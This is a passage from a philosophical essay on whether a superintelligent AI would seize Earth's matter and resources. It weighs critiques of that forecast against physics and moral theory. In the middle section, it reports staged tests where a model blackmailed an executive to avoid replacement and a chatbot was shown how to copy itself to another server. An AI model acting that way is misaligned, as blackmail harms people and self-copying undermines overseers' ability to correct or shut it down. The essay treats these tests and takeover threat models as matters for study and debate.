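In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, Chiang discussed Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that destroys civilisation and covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Most people find this absurd, and Chiang wondered why so many technologists don't. He suggested that they are used to organisations that act this way, since technology start-ups pursue growth single-mindedly, try to wipe out their competitors and pay little attention to the damage. He argued that superintelligence is such a vague idea that Silicon Valley's technologists could just as well have pictured a kindly genie, or a mathematician absorbed in theorems too abstract for humans to follow, but they pictured unrestrained capitalism.

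Chiang also thought the strawberry machine lacks insight, the ability to recognise patterns in one's own behaviour and ask whether they make sense. People have this ability, but he didn't think companies do.

The mathematician is a poor choice of alternative, because Minsky's theorem prover is also a mathematician and still takes over the Earth. The machine in the Bit Universe also strips the human region, though it has no shareholders. So one can reach the conclusion without thinking about companies, whatever first made it seem natural to people in California.

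The comparison also supports the argument in one respect. A logging company can cut down a forest without hating it or the people who live in it. If Chiang is right about companies, they already behave as the argument says an AI would, because they pursue an open-ended goal and are indifferent to whatever it leaves out. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) quote a paper by Leggett that uses the comparison this way. Leggett describes the corporate market as a machine that is already better than any human at manipulating people, and to which we have given "the single, overarching goal of obtaining a return to capital". Pinker thinks that no sophisticated society would invent a single-minded system and give it power, but on Leggett's account ours already has.

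But many organisations have goals without growing. A family bakery can run for decades with one shop. Listed companies expand partly because their investors can always find a use for more money and because rivals will take any customers they neglect. A machine needn't have investors or rivals. Chiang is right that limitless growth is a feature of particular institutions, so anyone who predicts it of an AI has to explain what in the AI's goal or situation would produce it.

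### An ideology of limitless expansion

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, trace the picture to a set of beliefs about the future. In a 2024 paper, they call these beliefs the TESCREAL bundle, after the initials of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Some people in these overlapping movements hope to redesign human beings, settle space and fill the distant future with as much value as possible. Gebru and Torres link the movements historically to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that they motivate the race to build AI that can do everything people can.

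Such beliefs could shape a prediction about matter. Bostrom argued in 2003 that every delay in settling space wastes starlight that could have supported worthwhile lives. Someone who already thinks of an unused star as a loss will find it natural that a superior mind would too.

Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, argues that hardly any of the world's 8.3 billion people share these hopes. Torres says most people don't care about "plundering the cosmos" to maximise value or want to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology's "prophets" of claiming that godlike AI is inevitable and that only they can keep humanity safe from it. *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk published on Idle Words, describes the computer that takes over the world as "a staple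 scifi trope", though one that enough people believe in to deserve an answer.

The usual reply is that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Johannes Kepler looked for laws of planetary motion partly because he believed that God had arranged the heavens in harmony, but the planets follow his laws whether or not that belief is true. Torres's point about public opinion is important in deciding what anyone should build, but it doesn't help predict what a machine would do once built.

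The origins of a belief matter when people have little other evidence for it. We have reason to trust a belief less if it rests mainly on seeming obvious to a certain group, and the group's history explains why it would seem obvious even if it were false. This objection doesn't weaken the conditional part of the conversion argument, because anyone can check the proof that an indifferent maximiser takes whatever raises its score. The estimate that real AI systems will be indifferent maximisers is more open to the objection, since it relies much more on judgement.

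Some proponents note that the worry extends beyond Silicon Valley. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Alexander adds that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies.

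This is a good answer to the charge that the warnings are a sales technique, but a weaker one to Gebru and Torres, who think the ideology came first and the companies grew out of it. The figure also covers every way AI might cause a catastrophe, so we can't tell from it how many of the researchers expect an AI to use up the resources people live on.

### A review of 81 papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil examined how far academic writing about AI and human extinction depends on unstated assumptions. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large indexes of academic publications, for work that mentioned AI together with terms such as "human extinction" or "catastrophic risk". They found 233 items, or 188 after removing duplicates, and kept 110 after reading the abstracts. At least two of the three reviewers then read each article, using a coding sheet based on their research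 questions, and they dropped 29 that didn't fit their criteria, leaving 81.

Bareis and colleagues asked how the papers they reviewed define AI and connect it with extinction, how they estimate when a loss of control might happen, and what economic, material and political conditions they take into account. They conclude that the papers mostly conceive of AI in human terms. Many treat humans as the rival that AI must beat, and use games and benchmarks to compare the two. A considerable share refer to consciousness, sentience or autonomy, often without explaining how a machine would acquire them. One paper predicts that AI will develop motivations as it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Almost none discuss the chips, money and infrastructure that AI depends on.

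The paper about mortality makes the mistake that Pinker describes, so the complaint does fit some papers. But the reviewers count much more than this as anthropomorphic, including comparisons between a machine's test score and a person's. Someone could make that comparison while thinking that AI has no desires at all. None of the three research questions covers whether a paper's argument depends on an appetite or on means-end reasoning. The reviewers also report most of their results in phrases such as "many papers" rather than as counts, so readers can't work out how common each assumption is.

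The sample is also limited because Bareis and colleagues left out blogs, books and commentaries, although they cite an earlier review which found that such writing dominates the debate. They acknowledge that critical voices seem to publish outside the two indexes as well.

Most importantly, the review studies how papers frame AI and doesn't test whether an AI would convert anything. A conclusion can be true even if many papers argue for it carelessly. The reviewers therefore go beyond their evidence when they say that these futures are better described as "wishful worries" than as plausible ones that policymakers must prioritise. Their results show that many academics haven't argued well for the conclusion, which is a good reason to ask for better arguments.

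### Whether expecting restraint is also a projection

The charge of anthropomorphism can also apply to the critics. People often leave things alone because they feel pity, get tired, fear their neighbours or decide that they have enough. Evolution and upbringing produced these habits as well as greed. A machine without the history behind people's taste for conquest also lacks the history that made them kind or easily contented. Its treatment of a forest would depend on whether it had a use for the wood, and some critics doubt that it would even recognise wood as useful.

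LeCun and Zador expect people to set the machine's goals and remain in command, so they don't rely on the machine being kind. But that assumes developers can give a machine the goals they intend, which MIRI denies. The absence of a survival instinct doesn't settle whether they can.

The Human Progress article offers a different answer, that an intelligence might have no overarching ends and be "something that simply sits there, understanding without striving". Such a machine wouldn't need restraint. But it is harder to see who would pay for one, since a system that runs a factory has to aim at something. The factory system could still have modest aims, but somebody would have to give it those aims.

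In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, partly a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Carlsmith (2025) argues that an AI with alien motivations could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. Such an AI could leave a hospital standing because its instructions excluded demolition, even if it felt nothing for the patients. This argument avoids the charge of projection because it doesn't assume human decency. But developers would have to train the AI to show such restraint and check that it does, since its lack of animal ancestors wouldn't be enough reason to expect it.

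### How training could pass human traits on

LeCun and Zador are right that AI systems have no evolutionary history. But companies train language models on vast amounts of text by people who do have one, and the Human Progress author concedes that this matters. The essay describes a simulation in which Claude played an email agent at a fictional company. When Claude learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, it threatened to expose him. The author thinks Claude was continuing a story, because the researchers had filled the scenario with hints pointing towards blackmail. Quanta Magazine describes another staged test, in which researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, then gave it a company email that explained how it might copy itself to another server.

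These set-ups are poor evidence that a model has a lasting desire to survive. But the author also says role-play can work just like deception, which is reason enough not to give today's agents unrestricted access to people's email and bank accounts. The same should hold for resources. If an agent moves money or takes over computers because it is imitating an ambitious executive, the owner loses them whether or not the agent wanted them.

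Human writing contains a lot about keeping promises, sharing and leaving wild places alone, and a model could learn these as well as greed. Training on human text therefore weakens both the claim that machines can't have human vices and the claim that an AI's goals would be entirely alien to ours. Which traits a model ends up with presumably depends on the later stages of training, where developers reward some kinds of behaviour and discourage others.

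Developers, most of whom work for companies, choose those rewards. The HAL essay is based on *The Selfish Machine*, a paper its author wrote with Simon Friedrich. The paper compares today's AI development to the domestication of animals, because people decide which systems get to "reproduce". It argues that this favours friendly and obedient systems, and that selfish ones would be expected only if AI systems had to compete without human supervision. But an obedient system takes on the aims of whoever gives the orders. If a company tells an AI to increase the company's revenue as far as possible, the AI's growth-seeking goal comes from that instruction, not from anyone's projection.

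Chiang meant his comparison as a reason to doubt the technologists' fears, but it also describes a way they could come true. Dave Rollo makes this connection in *Growth mania is fueling dangerous advances in AI* (2026), where he blames the reckless speed of AI development on the pursuit of economic growth as an end in itself. The criticism of ideology can also show how the fears might come true. Torres quotes an October 2026 post in which Musk, who runs an AI company, called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts up a larger one, and many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace us. A developer who believed that might deliberately build a system to expand without limit.

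This kind of prediction is narrower than instrumental convergence, because it concerns AI systems that particular people build for particular reasons rather than minds in general. Laws and different incentives could change the outcome, just as they change what logging companies do. Neither Chiang nor Rollo shows that training would turn a company's desire for growth into a final goal that the AI kept pursuing against the company's wishes. An AI told to increase revenue may treat that as one task among many and stop when its owner says so.

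## The objection that a non-human mind might not see resources where we do

One objection is that people decide what counts as a resource according to human purposes. A machine with different purposes, techniques or understanding of the world might have no use for steel, or might not even recognise it as a distinct kind of thing. This is separate from the objection that the argument projects human drives onto machines. Critics who make that objection mostly accept that steel and farmland are resources, and doubt only that a machine would be greedy for them.

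### How matter becomes a resource

The economist Erich Zimmermann built a theory of minerals on this idea in 1933. Bradley (2007), in *Resourceship*, quotes his description of the Earth before people existed, with coal beds, oil pools and fertile soil already in place, "but there were no resources". Zimmermann used "resource" to mean the function a substance performs in reaching some end, not the substance itself. His best-known line, "Resources are not, they become", appears in the 1951 edition of his book.

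Chemists had known about uranium since 1789, for example, but for well over a century manufacturers used it mainly to colour glass and pottery. At the end of 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons could split the uranium nucleus, and by 1942 the United States government was buying ore to make a bomb. The ore had not changed, but people had learned how to use it for something they wanted.

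A resource is therefore a relation between some matter, a goal and a set of techniques. Let $\Pi_0$ be the plans a system can carry out without a lump of matter $m$, and $\Pi_m$ the plans it can carry out with it. The lump is a resource for that system if

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_m} \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi] > \max_{\pi \in \Pi_0} \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi]$$

The goal determines $U$, and the techniques determine which plans are in $\Pi_m$. For someone who wanted electricity, a tonne of uranium ore made no difference to the best available plan in 1930, but it did by 1960.

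Zimmermann tied resources to people, writing that "a man-less universe is void of resources", because he thought purposes come from human minds. But the inequality applies to anything that ranks outcomes, including the paperclip machine. A resource is always a resource for some agent, but that agent needn't be human.

Hill (1990), in *Resources, Resistances, and Economic Growth*, extends Zimmermann's theory to "resistances", the features of the environment that hinder what people want to do. New technology can turn a resistance into a resource by giving people a way to use it. This weakens the hope that a superintelligent AI would overlook the Earth, since a system with far more techniques than we have would presumably find uses for more kinds of matter.

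New techniques can also make old resources less important. Bradley recounts how William Stanley Jevons warned in 1865 that coal costs would threaten England's industry, perhaps within a lifetime. Jevons assumed that demand would grow by 3.5% a year, but it grew by 3% until 1880, by 2% until the end of the century and by less than 1% after that, while real prices hardly changed. He scarcely imagined that other domestic fuels would replace coal, as North Sea oil and gas began to do in the late 1960s. His mistake is a reason not to infer a superintelligence's needs from what we would need in its place. But demand for coal still rose, and the British kept digging up more of it for decades before they had a better alternative.

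### Whether a fast mind would bother with atoms

Members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped technology would radically extend human abilities, argued about this in March 1999. Yudkowsky had called our treatment by superintelligent "Powers" a coin flip. Billy Brown (1999), in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, was more hopeful. He thought an AI that could improve itself very quickly would go from nanotechnology to something more exotic before anyone noticed, and he doubted it would still care about "its supply of atoms".

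Bostrom (1999) asked him the next day, in the same thread, why the AI wouldn't. He wrote that if it was "better off (however slightly) with these atoms than without them", everyone could be dead, unless people had been wise enough to make sure the AI was ethical.

Brown answered that atoms are mostly useful for clumsy things like electronic computers. An AI might convert a few cubic metres of matter into a computer within hours and move onto it. It would then think $10^{12}$ times faster than a human, so three days would feel like eight billion years, and any larger construction project would seem agonisingly slow. Brown expected the AI to leave, either for a "custom-engineered reality", if physics allows one, or for whichever part of the universe suited it best, such as the surface of a neutron star.

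Dan Clemmensen (1999), in *Migrating SI*, objected that an AI in a hurry wouldn't waste time on travel. He argued that if it wanted a neutron star it would make one out of the Sun, and if it had to leave it would take all the mass and energy it could. Brown pointed out that the solar system doesn't contain enough mass for a neutron star. He also thought it unrealistic to expect a superintelligence not to discover new physics, though nobody could know what it would find.

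Brown's argument about slowness depends on impatience. His question, "How willing are you to wait several days", is about human boredom. The economist Robin Hanson had already addressed this on the same list in *Re: Darwinian Extropy* (1996). Clemmensen had suggested that a very fast mind would ignore returns from outside the solar system because they would arrive too late to be useful. Hanson saw no reason why hardware speed should set a "natural discount rate", the rate at which a mind marks down a benefit for each year it has to wait.

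A machine that only counts paperclips has a discount rate of zero, so it would start the construction work and wait, or think about something else in the meantime. If it instead discounted a paperclip by one part in a billion for each year of its own experience, the clip would be worth about one three-thousandth of its original value after eight billion such years, and Brown would be right that the machine shouldn't bother.

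Brown and Bostrom don't contradict each other. Bostrom says what an AI would do if using the atoms made it better off, and Brown doubts that it would. Brown could be right if the AI's best techniques no longer required ordinary matter. But his appeal to unknown physics doesn't make that more likely than the opposite, that new physics would make ordinary matter more useful. The discovery of fission, for example, led governments to compete for uranium ore, which hardly anybody had wanted before.

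### A mind with a different picture of the world

Brown imagined an AI with better techniques than ours. In *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* (2025), the philosopher Maomei Wang considers an AI that represents the world differently from us. Her subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks people can. Forecasts that AGIs will seek power often assume without examination that these systems will model the world much as we do. Wang calls this assumption anthropomorphic and argues that without it, it is unclear whether an AGI would pursue the kinds of power researchers usually discuss, or any familiar kind.

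A system that maximises expected utility chooses a plan based on its utility function $U$ and on $P(o \mid \pi)$, its estimate of how likely each outcome $o$ is under plan $\pi$. Instrumental convergence is a claim about what happens when $U$ varies, and people who rely on it usually assume that the AI's estimates would be much like ours. But money, for example, helps with many goals only because of what it leads to, and the system's estimate of that is part of $P$.

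Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, presents the usual forecast as assuming only that the agent is minimally rational about means and ends. If Wang is right, we also need to know something about how the agent thinks the world works.

A world model also limits which plans a system can consider. A miner in 1900 who threw uranium ore aside to reach the silver never considered building a reactor, because he didn't know one was possible. An AI could likewise overlook plans that are obvious to us and think of plans that have never occurred to anyone.

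*Bounded Alignment* (2025) supports Wang's premise. It argues that an AGI's affordances, meaning the actions its surroundings make possible for it, will be very different from a human's. The AGI would therefore typically not share a framework of concepts with us, any more than we share one with other animals. This may be true, but the comparison isn't reassuring, because two creatures can need the same thing without sharing a concept of it. Rats eat harvested grain without having a concept of a harvest, and people clear forests without knowing how the animals in them see the trees.

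Wang's argument is most convincing for kinds of power that depend on human institutions. A banknote has value because people accept it, so a system that didn't model people's expectations would have no reason to collect banknotes. The same goes for votes and legal titles. The argument is less convincing for energy, because a battery can drive a motor regardless of what anyone believes.

How much an AI's world model would differ from ours also depends on how the AI was trained. Language models learn from human writing, so they already represent money and electricity in something like our terms. Some alignment researchers expect even very different minds to arrive at many of the same concepts, because some ways of summarising the world predict it better than others. That seems plausible for concepts like trees and dogs, but much less certain for the concepts a superintelligence might use in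 areas where we don't have any yet. The AI's model could be strange, but it couldn't be badly wrong, because an AI that couldn't predict the results of its actions wouldn't be capable enough to take over anything.

### What every computer has to use

We can partly infer from physics what even a very strange mind would need. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) starts from the premise that physical laws constrain intelligent beings "regardless of their motivations, culture or technology". One of these constraints is on erasing information.

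Take a memory cell that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, and reset it to 0. The cell could have been in either of two states and now can be in only one, so its entropy has fallen by $k \ln 2$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall. The surroundings must therefore gain at least as much entropy as the cell loses, and they gain it as heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer derived the minimum in 1961:

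$$Q \geq kT \ln 2$$

Here $T$ is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the bound is $1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 300 \times 0.693$, or about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules per bit.

Modern computers use roughly a billion times more energy than this, according to Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*. Condon, Doty and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits*, cite an International Energy Agency estimate that data centres consumed 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. A billionfold improvement in efficiency would reduce that to 485 kilowatt-hours, about what a family home uses in a month or two.

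The energy has to be usable. An ocean contains a vast amount of heat, but a computer at the same temperature as the ocean can't run on it. The computer needs a difference between its energy source and its surroundings, such as sunlight coming in and a cooler environment to take away waste heat. A rat can starve without knowing anything about calories, and an AI would likewise need usable energy even if it had no concept of energy.

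Landauer's bound is proportional to temperature, so the minimum energy needed to erase a bit at 3 kelvin is a hundredth of that at 300 kelvin. Somewhere cold to dump heat could therefore be valuable to a very large computer. This is a small point in Wang's favour, since people listing resources would probably leave out cold places.

But Landauer's bound sets only the minimum energy for erasing each bit, and a system might not need to erase many. One square metre of bright sunlight supplies about 1,000 joules a second, which at the bound is enough for more than $10^{23}$ erasures a second. An AI with a modest project could therefore run on a single solar panel.

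### Computing without erasing

In principle, a computer can avoid even this energy use. Landauer's argument applies only to steps that lose information, and in 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed how to compute without such steps. The computer keeps a record of every step, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs all its steps backwards, which clears the record without losing information. An AI that computed *reversibly* in this way might seem to need no steady supply of energy.

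Condon and colleagues explain that storing the record takes memory, which in Bennett's original method can grow in proportion to the number of steps. Later methods trade memory against time, and nobody knows whether a reversible machine can always match an ordinary one in both memory and time. Memory is made of matter, so a machine that saves energy by keeping its records needs more atoms to store them, and Brown's AI might still have to consider its supply of atoms.

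Reversible computers are also slow if they use no energy. Nothing pushes such a machine forwards, so it moves back and forth between steps at random and takes about $t^2$ steps to finish a calculation of $t$ steps. A million-step calculation would take about a trillion steps. Bennett proposed using a little energy on each step to keep the machine moving forwards, but then the total energy grows with the length of the calculation again.

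*Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) explains that errors also limit a reversible computer, which must use $kT \ln 2$ of energy for each bit of noise it expels into its surroundings. The computer can store the noise in its memory instead, but only until the memory is full. Sandberg adds that perception is also a limit, because a system that keeps observing the world has to overwrite its old observations or keep finding room for new ones.

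Condon and colleagues also point out that the energy spent on erasing a bit can be recovered. Their example is a single particle in a cylinder, where the top half stands for 1 and the bottom half for 0. A piston erases the bit by slowly pushing the particle into the bottom half, and recovers all the work by slowly moving back. But the particle could then be in either half again, so recovering the energy means losing the blank memory.

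Reversible devices aren't yet ready for widespread use, but a superintelligence could probably build much better ones, so the energy an AI needs for each calculation could fall enormously. That energy is unlikely to fall to zero for an AI that works fast, corrects its errors and keeps watching a changing world, and building or moving things would also take energy. An AI that is active on a large scale will therefore have some use for matter and usable energy, whatever concepts it has. We can't infer from physics that it would want to be active on a large scale, or that it would get what it needs from the Earth.

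### Why unfamiliar aims would not make people safe

Even if Wang is right and an AI takes no interest in money, farmland or steel, people wouldn't necessarily be safe from it. Wang herself argues that AGIs with non-human world models might discover kinds of power that nobody has thought to list, and that people have underestimated the resulting risks.

People can survive only within a narrow range of temperatures and with the right air to breathe, and a project can ruin these conditions without using them. Twentieth-century refrigerator manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons because they worked well as coolants, and for decades nobody knew that these gases would destroy the ozone that shields us from ultraviolet light. An AI that enclosed the Sun for power would leave the Earth in the dark, and the waste heat that MIRI warns about would be just as deadly if it came from a project nobody understood.

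Brown considered side effects and thought there was a very small chance that the AI's move to an engineered reality would destroy the Earth. He argued that if the project required extreme energies, the AI would probably have to carry it out somewhere else. This is a sensible reason for hope, but only if the AI uses little of the Earth's resources to get there, and Clemmensen doubted that it would. An unfamiliar project would also be harmless if it stayed small, but the strangeness of an AI's world model is no evidence that its project would be small or far away.

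If an AI saw resources where we don't, the danger would also be harder to spot. A government can watch for AI systems that buy power stations or move large sums of money because it knows what those are good for, but it can't easily watch for a kind of power it has no concept of. In 1930, for example, nobody would have thought to keep uranium ore from a dangerous government.

Wang therefore proposes that researchers treat "world model alignment" as a core part of AI alignment, alongside the better-known problem of giving an AI the right values. Suppose developers successfully train the paperclip machine to leave other people's property alone. The rule protects the hospital only if the machine's idea of property includes it. A steel beam's physical structure doesn't show who owns it, so a machine that saw the building only as metal and flows of heat could take the frame without breaking the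 rule as it understood it.

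## Whether "a better use for matter" is a value judgement

A person who says that the paperclip machine has a better use for a hospital's steel could mean three different things:

- The machine ranks a world in which the steel has become paperclips above one in which it still holds up the hospital. This describes the machine, and someone who hates its ranking can agree.
- Making the steel into paperclips is more efficient than leaving it in the frame. This has no meaning until somebody specifies an output.
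- Leaving the steel where it is would be a waste from an impartial standpoint, meaning one that doesn't favour any particular agent's goals. This is a moral claim.

To predict that the machine will demolish the hospital, we need only the claim about its ranking, with the costs of demolition included. Call the machine's utility function $U_M$, and let $V$ stand for moral value, however we measure that. A forecaster can consistently believe both

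$$U_M(\text{paperclips}) > U_M(\text{hospital}) \quad \text{and} \quad V(\text{paperclips}) < V(\text{hospital})$$

because these are different functions.

The machine doesn't need a notion of waste either. If we multiply all its scores by a positive number $a$ and add any constant $b$, so that $U'(o) = aU(o) + b$, it makes the same choices. The world with the hospital could score zero, a billion or minus a billion, as long as the world with more paperclips scores higher. Idle steel looks like a loss on some of these scales and not on others, but the machine behaves the same on all of them.

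Bostrom keeps the prediction separate from questions of value in a similar way. By "intelligence" he means only skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and he avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers mean more by it. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. If a dentist offers this man an agonising appointment on Tuesday or a slightly uncomfortable one on Wednesday, we know he will book Tuesday, whether or not we think he is irrational. Bostrom adds that even if there are objective moral facts that would move any fully rational agent, a system could fail to grasp them and still be very powerful.

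### Efficient at what?

Engineers measure efficiency by dividing useful output by input:

$$\eta = \frac{\text{useful output}}{\text{input}}$$

Suppose a diesel engine burns fuel that releases 100 megajoules. It delivers 40 megajoules as motion at the shaft and 45 as heat that pipes could carry into a nearby building, and the other 15 escape. For the same physical process, someone who wants to drive a pump will call the engine 40% efficient, someone who wants to heat the building will call it 45% efficient, and someone who wants both will say 85%.

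If we counted all the energy an engine puts out as useful, it would be 100% efficient, because energy is conserved. We get a lower figure only by counting some of the output as waste, and what we count as waste depends on what somebody wants from the engine.

Once we have chosen an output, physics limits how much of it anyone can get. An engine that takes in heat at temperature $T_h$ and gives off the rest at $T_c$ can turn at most a fraction $1 - T_c/T_h$ of that heat into work. Between 600 and 300 kelvin, the limit is half for any engine. Sunlight that falls on bare rock loses most of its capacity to do work, and nobody can get it back. But free energy isn't a neutral measure of waste, because it measures how much work someone could have done with the sunlight, not whether anybody needed that work done.

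Bostrom describes better technology as more efficient ways of turning inputs into "valued outputs", and points out that people can value the results differently. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but the Luddite handloom weavers, who expected the looms to make their skills worthless, may have had good reasons to oppose them. He concludes that we have to judge a technology's costs and benefits by the final values of some specified agent.

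Whether a tonne of steel is used efficiently also depends on what it is used for. Building a hospital with it is a good way to treat patients but a bad way to make paperclips. If the intended output is paperclips, saying that a machine would use the steel more efficiently only restates the machine's ranking of uses. If nobody has named an output, the claim sounds like physics but relies on an unstated preference. Critics are right to be suspicious of claims that an AI would use the Earth's matter more efficiently if those claims don't say what the matter would be used for.

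### When an idle star is a waste

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) makes the moral claim openly. It begins with suns "illuminating and heating empty rooms" while usable energy runs down across the universe. An advanced civilisation could have used that energy to support people living worthwhile lives, so Bostrom counts every year of delay in settling space as a loss.

Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes ours, contains about $10^{13}$ stars. If each could support $10^{10}$ people, the supercluster could hold $10^{23}$ people at a time. If a life lasts about a century, each second of delay means the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. A civilisation that ran human minds on computers could support far more. Bostrom assumes that one star could power $10^{42}$ operations per second and that $10^{17}$ are enough for one brain,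 which gives $10^{25}$ minds per star and $10^{38}$ in the supercluster.

Bostrom states the moral premises he needs to conclude from these numbers that resources are being wasted. He assumes that the lives would be worth living, that one person's welfare doesn't count for less because many other happy people exist, and that a good thing doesn't count for less because it happens later. He argues that the last two premises can be weakened somewhat without changing the conclusion. But he also considers the view that we have obligations mainly to people who exist or who will exist anyway. On that view, unlived lives are not a loss in themselves, and an idle star matters only if people alive today could survive long enough to benefit from it.

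So whether an idle star is a waste depends on which moral theory is correct, though the paperclip machine would rank the star the same way under any theory. Bostrom's paper advises putting safety ahead of speed and doesn't forecast what an AI would do. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay uses up very little of that time. He calculates that lowering the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years, which is 1% of a billion.

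A galaxy full of paperclips would be as much of a waste as an empty one by the standard of *Astronomical Waste*, because neither contains anybody. An AI built to maximise paperclips would rank the paperclip-filled galaxy as an excellent result.

Some writing blurs this difference. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on a website about effective altruism, says that Bostrom used the phrase for the loss from delayed expansion, but that many writers now use it for the loss from failed or flawed expansion, including human extinction. It quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who says that extinction would mean losing "literally astronomical amounts of utility". Here "utility" means moral good, whereas in the argument about the paperclip machine it means a score that represents what the machine prefers. A superintelligence would settle the galaxy to avoid wasting moral good only if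 it shared Bostrom's values, but a reader who confuses the two meanings may conclude that any superintelligence would do so.

The image of empty rooms encourages the same confusion. An empty room suggests an unfulfilled purpose because people build rooms to be used, but nobody built the stars for a purpose. Bostrom predicted in 2012, without relying on this image, that a superintelligence would probably expand into space. He argued that an AI that could build one self-copying probe could collect resources with very little effort, so even a small benefit by its own standards would make the project worthwhile.

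### Whether Yudkowsky assumes that life is better than paperclips

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013) accused Yudkowsky of bringing in a value judgement without defending it. *LessWrong on morality and logic*, a post on Pigliucci's blog Rationally Speaking, responded to an essay in which Yudkowsky argued that morality is a matter of logic. In Yudkowsky's example, three people find a pie at the same moment and one of them wants all of it. Yudkowsky thinks "fairness" here names a procedure that gives each person a third, whatever anyone wants. Likewise, he thinks "better" names a particular function for ranking outcomes. Another function might rank a universe of paperclips highest, but he thinks that wouldn't make it better, because the function we mean by "better" puts life and consciousness above paperclips.

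Pigliucci agreed that moral reasoning is a kind of applied logic, but objected that logic needs axioms. He wrote that Yudkowsky had "simply sneaked in the assumption that life and consciousness are better than paperclips", which neither logic nor physics can justify. Pigliucci thought biology could justify it, because morality makes sense for conscious social animals with certain needs.

Several readers doubted that Yudkowsky and Pigliucci really disagreed. One expected Yudkowsky to say that facts about human beings explain why we care about this function and not the paperclip one. Pigliucci answered that Yudkowsky couldn't coherently say that after claiming that morality is logic "all the way down". Another reader tried to replace the word "better" with a phrase that wasn't a synonym. For Yudkowsky, he suggested a phrase about what an ideal human's brain would rank more highly, and for Pigliucci,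 one about what a sound moral reasoner would conclude. He then saw little disagreement between them. Pigliucci still saw one, because he thought Yudkowsky had left out human nature.

Pigliucci and Yudkowsky disagree about human ethics, but the forecast about the machine holds whichever of them is right. If Pigliucci is right that morality starts from the needs of social animals, a machine that isn't a social animal lacks that starting point, so there is little reason to expect it to spare the hospital. If Yudkowsky is right about what "better" means, the machine is looking for a use for matter that yields more paperclips, not a better use, and it may understand that people would call this worse. His sentence about atoms is more precise than the slogan, since he writes that the AI can use them for "something else".

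The reader can also use the trick with the blank to test arguments for conversion, by replacing "better use" with "use that the system ranks higher". The hospital argument still works after the change. An argument that a superintelligence will settle the galaxy so that starlight doesn't go to waste needs an extra premise about what the superintelligence values.

### Whether taking the means to one's ends is a norm

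Even without the word "better", the forecast that the machine will take the steel may still depend on a value judgement, because it assumes that the machine takes suitable means to its ends. Many philosophers regard this as a norm, a standard that agents ought to meet and can fail to meet. A man who wants to keep his tooth, knows that only a dentist can save it and still doesn't go is making some kind of mistake.

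In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard asks where the norm of taking the means to our ends gets its authority. She objects that rationalists, who treat the norm as a truth that reason discovers, can't explain how it moves us to act. Empiricists, who follow David Hume, start from desires that already move us, and she objects that they can't explain how the norm guides us. Korsgaard bases the norm's authority on the agent's autonomy, its capacity to govern itself. She also argues that the norm can't be reason's only requirement, because reason can't require us to pursue the means unless it also requires us to have certain ends.

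Korsgaard's view seems to undermine the forecast about the paperclip machine. Nothing requires anyone to make paperclips, and if the machine has no required ends, then on her view it isn't required to take the steel. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, describes a similar intuition, that there is no genuine requirement to take the means to ends one merely happens to desire.

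But the forecast is about the machine's disposition, a stable tendency to find and carry out plans that produce more paperclips, and not about whether the machine ought to take the steel. In a later lecture, *The Myth of Egoism*, Korsgaard (1999) separates the "ought" of advice from the "ought" of expectation, as when we say that somebody who left the office an hour ago ought to be home by now. She agrees that we can reliably predict that people will be motivated to take the means to their ends, but denies that being predictable makes this a requirement of reason. If we could predict equally well that people cry and stamp their feet when criticised, nobody would think that reason required them to.

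Korsgaard aims to show that rationality is more than a tendency. She compares reaching a conclusion by reasoning to jumping off a cliff, and merely being caused to believe it to falling off. She might well say that the paperclip machine is merely caused to reach its conclusions. It would demolish the hospital in either case, but the distinction would matter for deciding whether it is an agent in her sense or responsible for what it does.

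The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will do it. If he decides to press it, his attitudes fit together, but on theories that base our reasons on what is really valuable, he still ought not to press it. Philosophers who accept these theories and those who reject them would both want him stopped.

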